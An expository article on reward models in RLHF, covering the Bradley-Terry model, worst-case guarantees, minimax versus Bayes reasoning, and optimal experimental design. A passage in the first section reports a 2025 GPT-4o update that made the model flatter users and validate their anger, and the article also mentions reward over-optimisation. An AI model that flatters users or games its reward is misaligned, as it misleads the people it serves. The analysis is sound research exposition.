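# What worst-case guarantees can and cannot tell us about reward model reliability

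## Reward models, preference data and the parts of a guarantee

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models use the reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, because training needs scores for far more responses than people could read. How far to trust those scores is partly a statistical question, and statisticians have answered some of it with guarantees, which are proved limits on how wrong a fitted model can be under stated assumptions.

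### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method's statistics, describes three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people wrote. They then show people pairs of responses, record which one each person judged better, and fit a reward model to these records, called preference data. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly on the reward model. Developers rely mostly on comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. In one record from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, somebody asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred the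 second. PRISM also includes ratings and details about the participants, but developers usually fit a reward model to only the question, the two answers and the choice. A single comparison in that form does not show how much better the second answer was.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

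P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A to the given prompt, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a large difference gives near-certainty. Since only the difference matters, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, so Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only within one prompt. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists this weakness among the reasons learned rewards are fragile.

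Most of the theory adds a second assumption, that reward is linear: r = θ · φ, where φ is a list of known features of the prompt and response, and θ is a list of weights to estimate. Suppose there are two features, whether the answer is correct (1 or 0) and its length in hundreds of words, with weights 2 and −0.5. Response A is correct and 300 words long, so its reward is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Response B is wrong and 100 words long, so its reward is −0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A.

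Fitting reverses this calculation by finding the θ under which the recorded choices are most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate. If 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(73/27), or about 1. A and B differ by one unit of correctness and two units of length, so the data determine only that the first weight plus twice the second is about 1. The weights (2, −0.5) and (0, 0.5) both satisfy this, although the second pair describes people who like long answers and don't care about correctness. More votes on A and B would never distinguish these two possibilities, but votes on two correct answers of different lengths quickly would, which is why the choice of comparisons matters. With many different pairs, the calculation becomes an ordinary logistic regression on differences in features, as Liu and colleagues point out.

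In a language model, the features are the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat these features as fixed and estimate only the weights applied to them. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since OpenAI could also train the features for InstructGPT, an early and influential RLHF system. It is a large simplification because a network whose features are also trained is no longer linear in its parameters.

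The last stage produces a policy, the rule that gives each possible response a probability for each prompt. Developers look for the policy π that maximises

average reward − τ × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the language model before this stage, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and τ sets the price of moving. The solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales. If the original model was equally likely to give A or B, and the reward difference is 1, then τ = 1 yields odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of A, while τ = 0.1 yields odds of about 22,000 to 1. The same multiplication applies to mistakes. An error of 0.2 in the reward difference shifts the odds by a factor of 1.2 in the first case and 7.4 in the second.

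Some methods, such as the well-known direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the solution above relates rewards to policy probabilities, so developers can substitute the probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly. Direct preference optimisation therefore still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

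Regret is a standard measure of the result's quality. It is the true reward of the best available policy minus the true reward of the chosen one. With the rewards above, a policy that always gives B when it could give A has a regret of 1.

### Where learned rewards stand in 2026

Human preference is now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names two others: verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code, and rubrics, where an AI judge marks a response against a list of criteria and combines the marks into a score. Developers tend to rely on checkers where they exist. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable rewards as the primary stage and puts RLHF near the end, to improve instruction-following and interaction quality. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA combined the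 two kinds of training for the successor model, routing each sample to a checker or a reward model. NVIDIA then used RLHF, with newly collected preference data, as the main way to train a separate chat specialist, whose skills it distilled into the final model.

*RRC* (2026) distinguishes the older type of reward model, which outputs a score directly, from generative reward models, which produce an assessment as text. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with reward models of more than one type. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, the language model itself acts as judge, trained with rubrics and only a small set of human annotations.

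Developers still use preference data. NVIDIA trained the generative reward model of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) partly on public collections of human preferences. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) is even closer to the textbook method. Its developers trained a generative model on preference pairs with a loss like the classic one, then converted its confidence score into a Bradley-Terry win rate. So current systems still use the Bradley-Terry formula, but a short list of fixed features with linear weights poorly describes a model that reasons in text before it scores. Theorems about linear rewards apply to such systems mostly by analogy. They apply even less to a judge like DeepSeek's, since few of its errors can come from chance variation in a large sample of human answers.

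### The form of a guarantee

Guarantees for reward models look varied, but nearly all of them fit one sentence:

> For every truth in class C, with probability at least 1 − δ over data collected in manner Q, loss L is at most ε.

The smallest example has a single pair of responses, A and B. Let p be the share of some population that prefers A. A researcher asks 1,000 people, drawn independently at random from that population, which response they prefer, and estimates p by the share who choose A. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent answers, gives a complete guarantee that for every p between 0 and 1, the estimate lies within 0.043 of p with probability at least 95%.

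The class C is the set of truths that the guarantee covers. Here it contains every possible p, so the researcher has assumed nothing about people's tastes. For reward models C is much narrower, and typically contains only linear rewards of limited size with answers that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the real process lies even slightly outside C, the guarantee does not apply. The words "for every" reflect the minimax approach, which picks the procedure with the smallest worst-case expected loss. A Bayes rule instead minimises the average loss over a prior distribution on truths.

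The number δ is the chance of an unlucky sample, as assessed before the answers arrive. If the survey were repeated many times, at most 5% of the estimates would miss by more than 0.043. Once the answers are in, δ is not the probability that this particular estimate is wrong. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% widens the margin from 0.043 to 0.062.

The slot Q covers who answers, how many answers there are, whether they are independent, and which questions people see. The design is the plan of which questions to ask and how often to ask each. If the 1,000 answers come from 100 people who each answer ten times and never change their minds, the survey has only 100 independent answers and the margin grows to 0.136. If the 1,000 people are paid annotators, the margin is 0.043 again, but p is now the share among annotators, so the guarantee doesn't cover the people who will use the product.

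Changing the loss L can make a guarantee impossible, even if the data, the people and δ stay the same. Suppose the researcher wants to estimate the difference in reward between A and B instead of the share p. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, p = 0.5 corresponds to a difference of 0, and an estimate of 0.543 corresponds to a difference of about 0.17, which is a tolerable error. But practically everyone chooses A whether the true difference is 20 or 200, so the researcher cannot tell the two apart from 1,000 answers. Since C still contains every possible truth, no finite ε works. Researchers usually fix this by shrinking C, assuming that rewards cannot exceed some limit.

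Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear rewards that shows what this repair costs. Their class C contains linear rewards with known features, a limit on the size of the features, a limit on the size of θ, and Bradley-Terry answers. The n compared pairs are given, so the chance lies only in how people answer. When the comparisons vary every direction of θ that the class allows, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

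constant × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n))

where d is the number of features. The factor γ depends on M, the product of the two limits, and it shrinks roughly like exp(−M) once M is large. Raising M from 1 to 5 means that the same ε takes about 870 times as many comparisons. The people's actual preferences may be identical in both cases. All that has grown is the range of truths the guarantee has to cover.

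The loss in this theorem is a distance between the estimated and the true θ, weighted by the feature differences in the data. It equals the root-mean-square error in the reward difference over the pairs that people actually compared. Errors along a direction of θ that no comparison tested therefore add nothing to the loss. In the earlier example, where people saw only A and B, the distance between the weights (2, −0.5) and (0, 0.5) is zero, though they describe quite different people.

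### Parameters, predictions and behaviour

The choice of L determines what a guarantee is about. It may be about the parameters θ, as in the guarantee above, or about the predicted preferences, that is, how often or by how much the model is wrong about which response a person will choose. It may also be about the behaviour of the policy that developers train on the model, in which case the natural loss is regret.

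The common measure of a reward model's predictions is pairwise accuracy, which *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, defines as the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. This measure is coarse because it counts a model as correct whether it gives the chosen response a 51% or a 99% chance of being preferred.

A made-up case shows how the targets differ. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. People have compared A with B many times, but nobody has ever seen C, which is a bad answer.

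| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Chance that A beats B | Regret of always giving the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | −2 | 73% | 0 |
| First fitted model | 1 | 0 | 3 | 73% | 3 |
| Second fitted model | 2 | 0 | −4 | 88% | 0 |

The first model perfectly predicts every comparison of the kind in the data, yet a policy that follows it gives the worst answer available. The second model's rewards are all twice their true size, so it overstates how strongly people prefer A, but this does no harm to a policy that picks the top-scoring answer. Parameters that were accurate in all directions would give both good predictions and good behaviour. However, neither good predictions nor good behaviour implies accurate parameters, and guarantees on parameters seldom cover all directions equally well.

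Zhu and colleagues prove that more data need not close the gap. In their four-response example, the policy that maximises the maximum likelihood reward estimate has an expected regret of at least 0.1 at every sample size n above one. In the same example, a policy that ranks its options by a pessimistic estimate of their reward has regret that falls in proportion to 1/√n. Their general bound for this pessimistic policy multiplies the bound on parameter error by a factor that depends on coverage, meaning how well the collected data represent the best policy's responses. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because training moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the data. Over-optimisation, in which true quality falls while the learned score keeps rising, belongs to this third target.

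Behaviour can also change while the reward model stays the same. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping the flattery in check. On this account the primary signal was no less accurate than before, so a guarantee about its parameters or predictions could have remained true while the policy learned from a different mixture of rewards.

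## Judging a procedure by its worst case or by its average

A guarantee that begins "for every truth in class C" describes a procedure's worst case. Between 1939 and his death in 1950, the mathematician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistics on judging procedures by their worst case. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Leonard Savage defended this standard and also collected the objections to it, but he ultimately favored judging procedures by their average.

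Their disagreement is easiest to follow on a small problem. A developer wants to know the agreement rate θ, which is how often a reward model picks the response a person would. The developer collects n independent labels, counts X agreements, and estimates θ from X.

### Risk functions

Suppose the loss is the squared error of the estimate. The risk function of a procedure δ gives its expected loss at each possible truth:

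R(θ, δ) = expected value of (δ(X) − θ)² when the true rate is θ

The risk of the raw proportion X/n is θ(1 − θ)/n. With 100 labels, it is 0.0025 at θ = 0.5 and 0.0009 at θ = 0.9. The square roots, 0.05 and 0.03, are easier to read, so "typical error" below means the square root of the risk.

A developer who ignores the labels and always answers 0.5 has a risk of (θ − 0.5)². That is zero if the truth is 0.5, but large if it is 0.9, where the answer is off by 0.4. So neither risk curve lies below the other everywhere, which is the normal situation. Statisticians discard a procedure if another does at least as well for every value of θ and better for some, and they call the remaining procedures admissible. But always answering 0.5 is admissible, since no other procedure has zero risk at θ = 0.5, so admissibility does little to help the developer choose.

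To rank the survivors, one has to boil each curve down to a number. Wald's minimax rule uses its highest point, and the Bayes rule its average over a prior distribution π:

minimax: choose δ to minimise the maximum over θ of R(θ, δ)

Bayes: choose δ to minimise ∫ R(θ, δ) π(θ) dθ

Wald compared the first rule to a game in which Nature picks the truth and the statistician picks the procedure. He knew that Nature does not try to hurt anyone. According to Giocoli's history *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Wald said only that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" for a statistician without a prior to act as if it did.

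### The prior behind a minimax estimate

Searching directly for the procedure with the lowest maximum risk is hard, so the usual method uses priors. The average of a risk curve cannot exceed its maximum, so for any prior, the lowest average that any procedure can achieve is a lower bound on the lowest maximum. The prior that gives the highest such bound is called the least favourable prior. If the Bayes rule for some prior has a flat risk curve, its maximum equals its average, which is the lower bound for that prior. No procedure can have a lower maximum, so the rule is minimax.

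Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, carries this out for a proportion. He starts with Beta(a, b) priors, which work as if the developer had already seen a agreements and b disagreements. The Bayes estimate is (X + a)/(n + a + b), and its risk is

[nθ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)²] / (n + a + b)²

The terms in θ² cancel if (a + b)² = n, and the terms in θ cancel if 2a(a + b) = n. Both hold when a = b = √n/2, which gives

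minimax estimate = (X + √n/2) / (n + √n), with risk 1 / (4(1 + √n)²) for every θ

With 100 labels, the developer adds five imaginary agreements and five imaginary disagreements to the data. If the model agreed with people 90 times, the estimate is 95/110, or 0.864. This estimate's typical error is 0.045 whatever the true agreement rate, while the raw proportion's typical error can reach 0.05.

That gain is small, and the minimax estimate is more accurate than the raw proportion only for true rates between about 0.29 and 0.71. At a true rate of 0.9, the raw proportion has a typical error of 0.03, a third lower than the minimax estimate's. With more labels, both the range and the gain shrink. At n = 10,000, the minimax estimate is more accurate only between 0.43 and 0.57, and even at 0.5 it reduces the typical error by just 1%.

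Savage took this example from Hodges and Lehmann's *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* (1950) and worked out how strong an opinion about the rate one would need to prefer the minimax estimate. With 100,000 observations, anyone who gives less than 84% probability to a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 should prefer the raw proportion. He concluded that the minimax rule is at best a rule of thumb.

The least favourable prior is also a strange thing to believe. It is centred on 0.5, and its standard deviation falls from 0.15 when n = 100 to 0.05 when n = 10,000. Ordering more labels is no reason to become more certain that a reward model agrees with people half the time. Which estimator is minimax also depends on the loss. Hoff notes that dividing the squared error by θ(1 − θ), which gives more weight to errors when θ is near 0 or 1, makes the raw proportion minimax, with the uniform prior as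 least favourable.

### Why admissible procedures look Bayesian

The link between the two rules holds for many problems besides those about proportions. Suppose only two truths are possible. Each procedure can be plotted as a point, with its risk under one truth on the horizontal axis and its risk under the other on the vertical axis. A statistician can reach any point on the line between two procedures by choosing between them with a suitably biased coin, so the available points form a region without dents. The admissible procedures lie on its lower-left edge. Each point on that edge has a straight line through it with the whole region on one side, and the line's slope corresponds to a pair of weights on the two truths. Those weights are a prior, and the procedure at that point is a Bayes rule for it.

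Wald's 1947 complete class theorem extends this to much more general problems. Under technical conditions, for any procedure, some Bayes rule or limit of Bayes rules does at least as well whatever the truth is. These limits include procedures used in practice, such as the raw proportion, which is the limit of (X + a)/(n + 2a) as a shrinks to zero.

Savage eventually thought that the study of admissibility led "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. Wald, however, insisted that priors were only mathematical tools for him, as Giocoli recounts. The theorem is compatible with Wald's view because it shows only that a sensible procedure behaves as if it came from some prior. That prior need not be anyone's opinion, and the one that produces the minimax estimate of an agreement rate plainly isn't.

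### Loss or regret

Savage's best-known complaint was about what Wald chose to minimise. Imagine somebody who is about to climb a ladder that may be defective. The payoffs, in units of utility, are Savage's:

| | Ladder is defective | Ladder is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 |
| Use the old ladder | −10 | +1 |

Minimax loss favours buying a new ladder, because the worst outcome is then −1 instead of −10. Suppose a free test gives the right verdict on 95% of defective ladders and 95% of sound ones. A person who climbs the old ladder if it passes, and buys a new one if it fails, gets −1.45 on average when the old ladder is defective, which is worse than −1. Minimax loss therefore favours buying a new ladder and ignoring the test, and the same goes for any test that ever passes a defective ladder. In his 1951 review of Wald's book, Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic"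 for this reason.

His remedy was to minimise the largest regret instead, where regret is how much worse an act does than the best act under the same truth. (Savage thought the word "regret" too emotional and called the quantity "loss".) Buying has a regret of 0 if the ladder is defective and 2 if it is sound. Using the old ladder has regrets of 9 and 0 in the same two cases. Following the test has expected regrets of 0.45 and 0.1, so its worst case is 0.45, compared with 2 for buying and 9 for using the old ladder. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours using the evidence over ignoring it.

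When we estimate an agreement rate, loss and regret are equal, because a perfect guess has zero squared error whatever the true rate is. Savage's charge of pessimism therefore doesn't apply. Wald regarded such problems as typical. Loss and regret differ when we measure the reward a policy earns, because in some possible situations no available policy earns much.

Minimax regret has problems too, and Savage gave an example. Someone offers an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Wrongly accepting and wrongly declining the bet carry equal regret, so minimax regret leads to tossing a fair coin over whether to accept, regardless of what is known about engines. Savage expected his readers in 1954 to see that betting against obsolescence was a very sound investment.

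The statistician Herman Chernoff found a deeper problem, which he published in 1954. Suppose a developer must choose one policy outright, and users want either short answers or detailed ones. The rewards here are made up:

| Policy | Reward if users want short answers | Reward if users want detail | Largest regret, choosing from A and B | Largest regret, choosing from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
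| A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 12 | – | 8 |

Minimax regret selects A when only A and B are available, but switches to B when C is added. The developer does not want C, but adding it reverses the choice between A and B because it raises the standard used to measure A's regret. Savage showed that this reversal can also happen when the developer may choose at random among policies. Minimax loss avoids the reversal, since B has the best worst-case reward with or without C, but it brings back the problem with the ladder.

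Savage accepted Chernoff's point but denied that it was fatal, since nobody he knew of had claimed that the rule finds the best act. He argued that a consistent notion of "best" requires a single ranking of all acts, and that any reasonable ranking of this kind already amounts to having personal probabilities. This is a fair defence of a rule of thumb, but it concedes a lot. Later attempts to rescue the rule partly succeeded. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight properties that a decision criterion should have and proved that a repeated version of minimax regret has all eight, but only in some problems. None of the common criteria has all eight.

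By then Savage had given up on minimax, and Giocoli reports that in 1961 he called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". In the preface to the 1972 edition of his book, he listed minimax rules among "ill-founded" devices. He had promised in 1954 to justify the standard methods of the day in terms of personal probability, but he now admitted that he had found no justification for one method after another.

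### What a worst-case promise is good for

Savage's early argument for minimax rules was nevertheless a good one, and his later change of mind does not refute it. Suppose a colleague with long experience urges a different act. The person who follows the minimax rule can reply that they can lose at most some amount L*, which anyone can check, and that the colleague's act could lose more. If L* is small, this reply may well settle the disagreement.

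L* becomes small with enough data. With 10,000 labels, the typical error of the minimax estimate is below 0.005 whatever the true agreement rate is. An enthusiast for the reward model and a sceptic can therefore both accept this figure without first agreeing on what rate to expect. An error averaged over a prior gives no such guarantee for the true rate. Jack Kiefer later applied the same worst-case reasoning to the choice of experiment.

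The class of truths can sometimes grow without raising the maximum risk. Suppose people give agreement scores anywhere between 0 and 1, with any distribution. Hoff proves that the same estimator, applied to the sum of the scores, is still minimax for their mean, with the same maximum risk. The risk doesn't rise because scores of exactly 0 or 1 are the hardest case, and the original problem already covered them.

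In other problems the worst case is useless. For the mean of a normal distribution with unknown and unlimited variance, every estimator has infinite maximum risk, so all of them are minimax. Hoff's "not-entirely satisfying" fix is to assume a cap on the variance, much as theorists of reward models assume a cap on rewards. Savage gave a more everyday example. A maker of paper napkins wants to decide how many to inspect, but does not know how much the public cares about quality. If he cannot gather data on the public, a strict minimax rule that allows for every possible public would lead him to stop making napkins. Savage thought that people in this position in practice use minimax methods to handle uncertainty about the product, which they can sample, and personal judgement to handle uncertainty about the public. That still seems a sensible way to divide the problem.

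### Whose prior?

Bayes rules need a prior, and the usual objection is that most problems do not come with one. In *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, Neyman (1962), one of the founders of modern hypothesis testing, described a problem that does. When two hybrid plants, each with one dominant and one recessive gene, are crossed, Mendel's laws give an offspring that shows the dominant trait a one in three chance of carrying two dominant genes. This prior is as much a part of the problem as the data are. Problems about the number of defective items in a lot, or the effect of a new chemical on cancer, come with no such prior. Neyman complained that some writers "authorize" a substitute prior, often a uniform one, and that others practically prescribe it. He thought this was "dogmatic" and solved no problem.

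A wrong prior can make an estimate much less accurate. Suppose the developer is confident that the agreement rate is about 0.9 and gives this opinion the weight of 100 labels. After 100 actual labels, the Bayes estimate is (X + 90)/200. If the true rate is 0.9, its typical error is 0.015, half that of the raw proportion. If the true rate is 0.5, its typical error is 0.20, four times that of the raw proportion. The estimate is still the best possible on average over the developer's prior, but that average offers little reassurance about a single reward model with one agreement rate.

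With enough data, the choice of prior usually matters little. Neyman credited Serge Bernstein and Richard von Mises with proving that, if the prior has a continuous density, the posterior distribution (the prior as revised by the data) tends to a limit that does not depend on the prior. He admired the result but thought it far from a full answer, because people often have few observations. An astronomer, for example, may have only one useful measurement of a galaxy's surroundings.

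Take all the Beta priors that have the weight of ten labels and a mean between 0.5 and 0.9. If 90% of the actual labels are agreements, the resulting estimates are:

| Actual labels | Range of Bayes estimates | Typical error of the raw proportion, if the true rate is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.700 to 0.900 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.864 to 0.900 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.8996 to 0.9000 | 0.003 |

The choice of prior matters more than chance variation in the answers when there are ten labels, but it hardly matters when there are 10,000, as long as the prior is in the set. Someone with a prior outside the set, centered on 50% and carrying the weight of a million labels, would still estimate 0.504 after seeing the 10,000.

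Savage conceded much of this. In a 1959 London lecture, published with a discussion in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), he described priors as "conspicuously personal and vague" and granted that opinions do not converge uniformly as evidence accumulates. But he replied that a statistician who refuses to state a prior still has to choose among procedures with different risk curves, and that this choice is subjective too. He added that even the formula connecting the data to the unknown quantity is an opinion, and he warned against taking simple models literally. That warning applies to both camps, because a minimax bound and a Bayes average usually rest on the same model of how people answer.

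Not everyone accepted that a rational person must have a single prior. The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known counterexample in 1961. In one version, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for red in the second urn can explain this, because it would have to be below a half when red wins and above a half when black wins. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, went through Savage's letters and found that he never denied choosing this way himself. He would consider a revised theory only if his critics could state its axioms, which they could not yet do.

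Robust Bayesians respond to such doubts by working with a set of priors. One version of their approach picks the procedure with the smallest average risk under the worst prior in the set. If the set contains a single prior, this is the Bayes rule. If it contains every prior, including those that put all their weight on one true value, it is Wald's minimax rule. For a case in between, suppose everyone involved accepts only that the agreement rate is above 0.8 with at least 80% probability. With 100 labels, the worst average risk of the raw proportion is then about 0.0018, reached when the prior puts 80% of its weight just above 0.8 and the rest at 0.5. The minimax estimate has a risk of 0.0021 under every prior, so this rather weak assumption is enough to reverse the ranking from the pure worst case.

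Someone still has to choose the set of priors, and one extreme prior in it may decide the outcome. Savage met this difficulty in 1954 when he proposed a minimax rule for groups whose members hold different priors. Each member calculates the regret of every act, and the group chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. He admitted that this was "flagrantly undemocratic", since an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or nearly all do.

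## Kiefer's optimality criteria and the equivalence theorem

The estimators compared so far all start from data already collected, but minimax reasoning can also help decide which data to collect. Kirstine Smith, a Danish doctoral student in London, used it this way in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values* (1918), two decades before Wald began his theory. She asked where to take a limited number of measurements when fitting a polynomial, such as a curve relating crop yield to fertiliser. More accuracy in one part of the range usually means less in another, so she looked for the plan that minimised the largest prediction error within the range.

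Smith solved the problem for polynomials up to the sixth degree. Each of her best plans divides the measurements equally among as many places as the polynomial has coefficients. She recognized two drawbacks: the experimenter has to know the degree beforehand, and the measurements cannot show that the curve has some other shape. According to Lohr's *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer* (2025), the paper went largely unnoticed for forty years.

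Jack Kiefer, who had studied under Wald, generalized the theory of optimal design in the late 1950s. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) describes his 1959 paper as the first exposition of optimal design in its modern form. Kiefer presented the paper for open discussion, which Wynn (1992), in *Introduction to Kiefer (1959)*, calls a "clash of statistical cultures". Atkinson, in *Randomisation, Replication, Response Surfaces and Rosemary*, recalls Kiefer complaining in his reply that many of the comments came from "a careless reading of my paper". Box and Draper (1959) raised a more lasting objection in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*. They worried more about a wrong model than about chance error.

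### From a design to the error of a prediction

Suppose an experimenter can take measurements at any input x in some region. Each measurement equals θ · φ(x) plus noise, where φ(x) is a list of d known features and θ is a list of d unknown weights. The noise is independent across measurements and has constant variance σ². For a straight line, φ(x) = (1, x), so θ contains the intercept and the slope.

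A design ξ gives each input x a share ξ(x) of the observations. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, let ξ be any probability measure on the inputs, so the shares must add up to one but need not correspond to whole numbers of observations. This makes the mathematics much easier, and the experimenter can round at the end.

The information matrix of a design is

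M(ξ) = Σ ξ(x) φ(x) φ(x)ᵀ

where φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ is the d-by-d table of products of the features. After N observations, the least squares estimate of θ has covariance matrix (σ²/N) M(ξ)⁻¹, so more information means smaller variances. If the design leaves some combination of weights untested, M(ξ) has no inverse. This happens when people compare only the responses A and B from the first example. The design's single feature vector is (1, 2), for one unit of correctness and two of length, so its information matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) and its determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0.

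The prediction at an input x has variance (σ²/N) v(x, ξ), where

v(x, ξ) = φ(x)ᵀ M(ξ)⁻¹ φ(x)

The scaled variance v leaves out the noise level and the sample size, so it measures only how well the design places its observations.

For a straight line on the interval from −1 to 1, Smith's best design puts half the observations at each end. The information matrix is then the identity matrix, and v = 1 + x². The variance is largest at the ends, where v = 2, and smallest in the middle, where v = 1. If the experimenter instead spreads the observations evenly over the interval, v = 1 + 3x², which reaches 4 at the ends. The even spread therefore needs twice as many observations to achieve the same worst-case variance.

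Neither M(ξ) nor v depends on θ, so least squares has the same prediction variance, and therefore the same risk, whichever straight line is true. An experimenter using least squares doesn't need to choose between the worst true line and an average over true lines, but still has to choose between the worst input and an average over inputs.

### Five ways to score a design

The information matrices of two designs often can't be ranked, because each design estimates some combinations of weights better than the other. Statisticians therefore reduce each matrix to a single number and label the usual ways of doing so with letters.

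| Criterion | Choose ξ to | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | minimise trace M(ξ)⁻¹ | the sum of the variances of the d separate weights, which is d times their average |
| D | maximise det M(ξ) | how small the joint confidence region for all the weights is |
| E | minimise the largest eigenvalue of M(ξ)⁻¹ | the variance of the worst-estimated combination c · θ, over all c of length 1 |
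| G | minimise the maximum of v(x, ξ) over x | the variance of the prediction at the worst input |
| I | minimise the average of v(x, ξ) over x | the variance of the prediction at an average input |

A D-optimal design maximises det M(ξ). The confidence region for θ is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det M(ξ), so maximising the determinant minimises this volume. It also minimises the geometric mean of the variances along the ellipsoid's axes, so the criterion is a kind of average.

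A quadratic curve on the same interval shows how the criteria differ. Now φ(x) = (1, x, x²) and d = 3. The three designs below use only the inputs −1, 0 and 1, in different proportions. Smaller numbers are better, except in the D column.

| Shares at −1, 0, 1 | A | D | E | G | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 9.00 | 0.148 | 6.84 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 8.00 | 0.125 | 5.24 | 4.00 | 2.13 |
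| 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | 8.33 | 0.096 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.22 |

The equal split, which is Smith's solution, is best for D and G. Putting half of the observations in the middle is best for A and I, and the best design for E puts even more there. These designs are optimal among all designs on the interval, including those that use other inputs.

Choosing between G and I is like choosing between Wald's rule and a Bayes rule, except that the worst case and the average are now over inputs. Compared with the equal split, the I-optimal design raises the largest v from 3 to 4, but it predicts more accurately for every x between about −0.66 and 0.66, two-thirds of the interval. *Fast Computation of Highly G-optimal Exact Designs via Particle Swarm Optimization* (2022) reports that I-optimal designs also had smaller prediction variances over much of the region in earlier comparisons of designs with fixed numbers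 of observations. I is probably better for someone who expects to make predictions all over the interval. G makes more sense if nobody knows where predictions will be needed, or if one bad prediction would do serious harm.

A and E depend on the units of measurement, a weakness the other three criteria avoid. If a developer starts measuring response length in words instead of hundreds of words, the weight on length becomes 100 times smaller and the variance of its estimate 10,000 times smaller. A and E will then give almost no weight to how well a design estimates the effect of length, although the responses haven't changed. The change of units multiplies every design's determinant by the same constant, so D ranks the designs as before. G and I are unaffected because predictions don't depend on the units.

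An experimenter may also care about just one weight. Kiefer and Wolfowitz, in *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (1959), found the best design for estimating the coefficient of x³ in a cubic, which puts a sixth of the observations at each end of the interval and a third at each of −½ and ½. Any plan that takes equal numbers of observations at equally spaced points needs over 38% more observations to estimate the coefficient as precisely. Smith's best design for predicting the whole cubic curve instead puts a quarter of the observations at each end and a quarter at each of −0.447 and 0.447.

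G uses the worst case over inputs and E the worst case over directions in parameter space. All five criteria take the features φ as given, so none covers the worst case over models. If the real curve isn't quadratic, v still describes the chance error in the fitted quadratic, but not the gap between the best quadratic and the real curve.

### The equivalence theorem

In the quadratic example, the same design was best for D and for G, and its largest v was 3, the number of weights. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this is no accident. Provided that the features are linearly independent and their values form a closed and bounded set, the following three statements about a design ξ are equivalent:

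1. ξ maximises det M(ξ), so it is D-optimal.
2. ξ minimises the largest v(x, ξ), so it is G-optimal.
3. The largest v(x, ξ) is exactly d.

Part of the proof takes one line. Average v over the design's own points, weighting each point by its share of the observations:

Σ ξ(x) v(x, ξ) = trace( M(ξ)⁻¹ Σ ξ(x) φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ ) = trace( M(ξ)⁻¹ M(ξ) ) = d

The average is d for every design with an invertible information matrix. A maximum cannot be lower than an average, so no design can bring the largest v below d. Any design whose largest v equals d is therefore G-optimal. Smith had already proved this bound for polynomials, using determinants, and had used it to show that her designs were the best possible. The argument is very similar to the one that identifies minimax estimators, where the average risk under a prior is a lower bound on the maximum risk.

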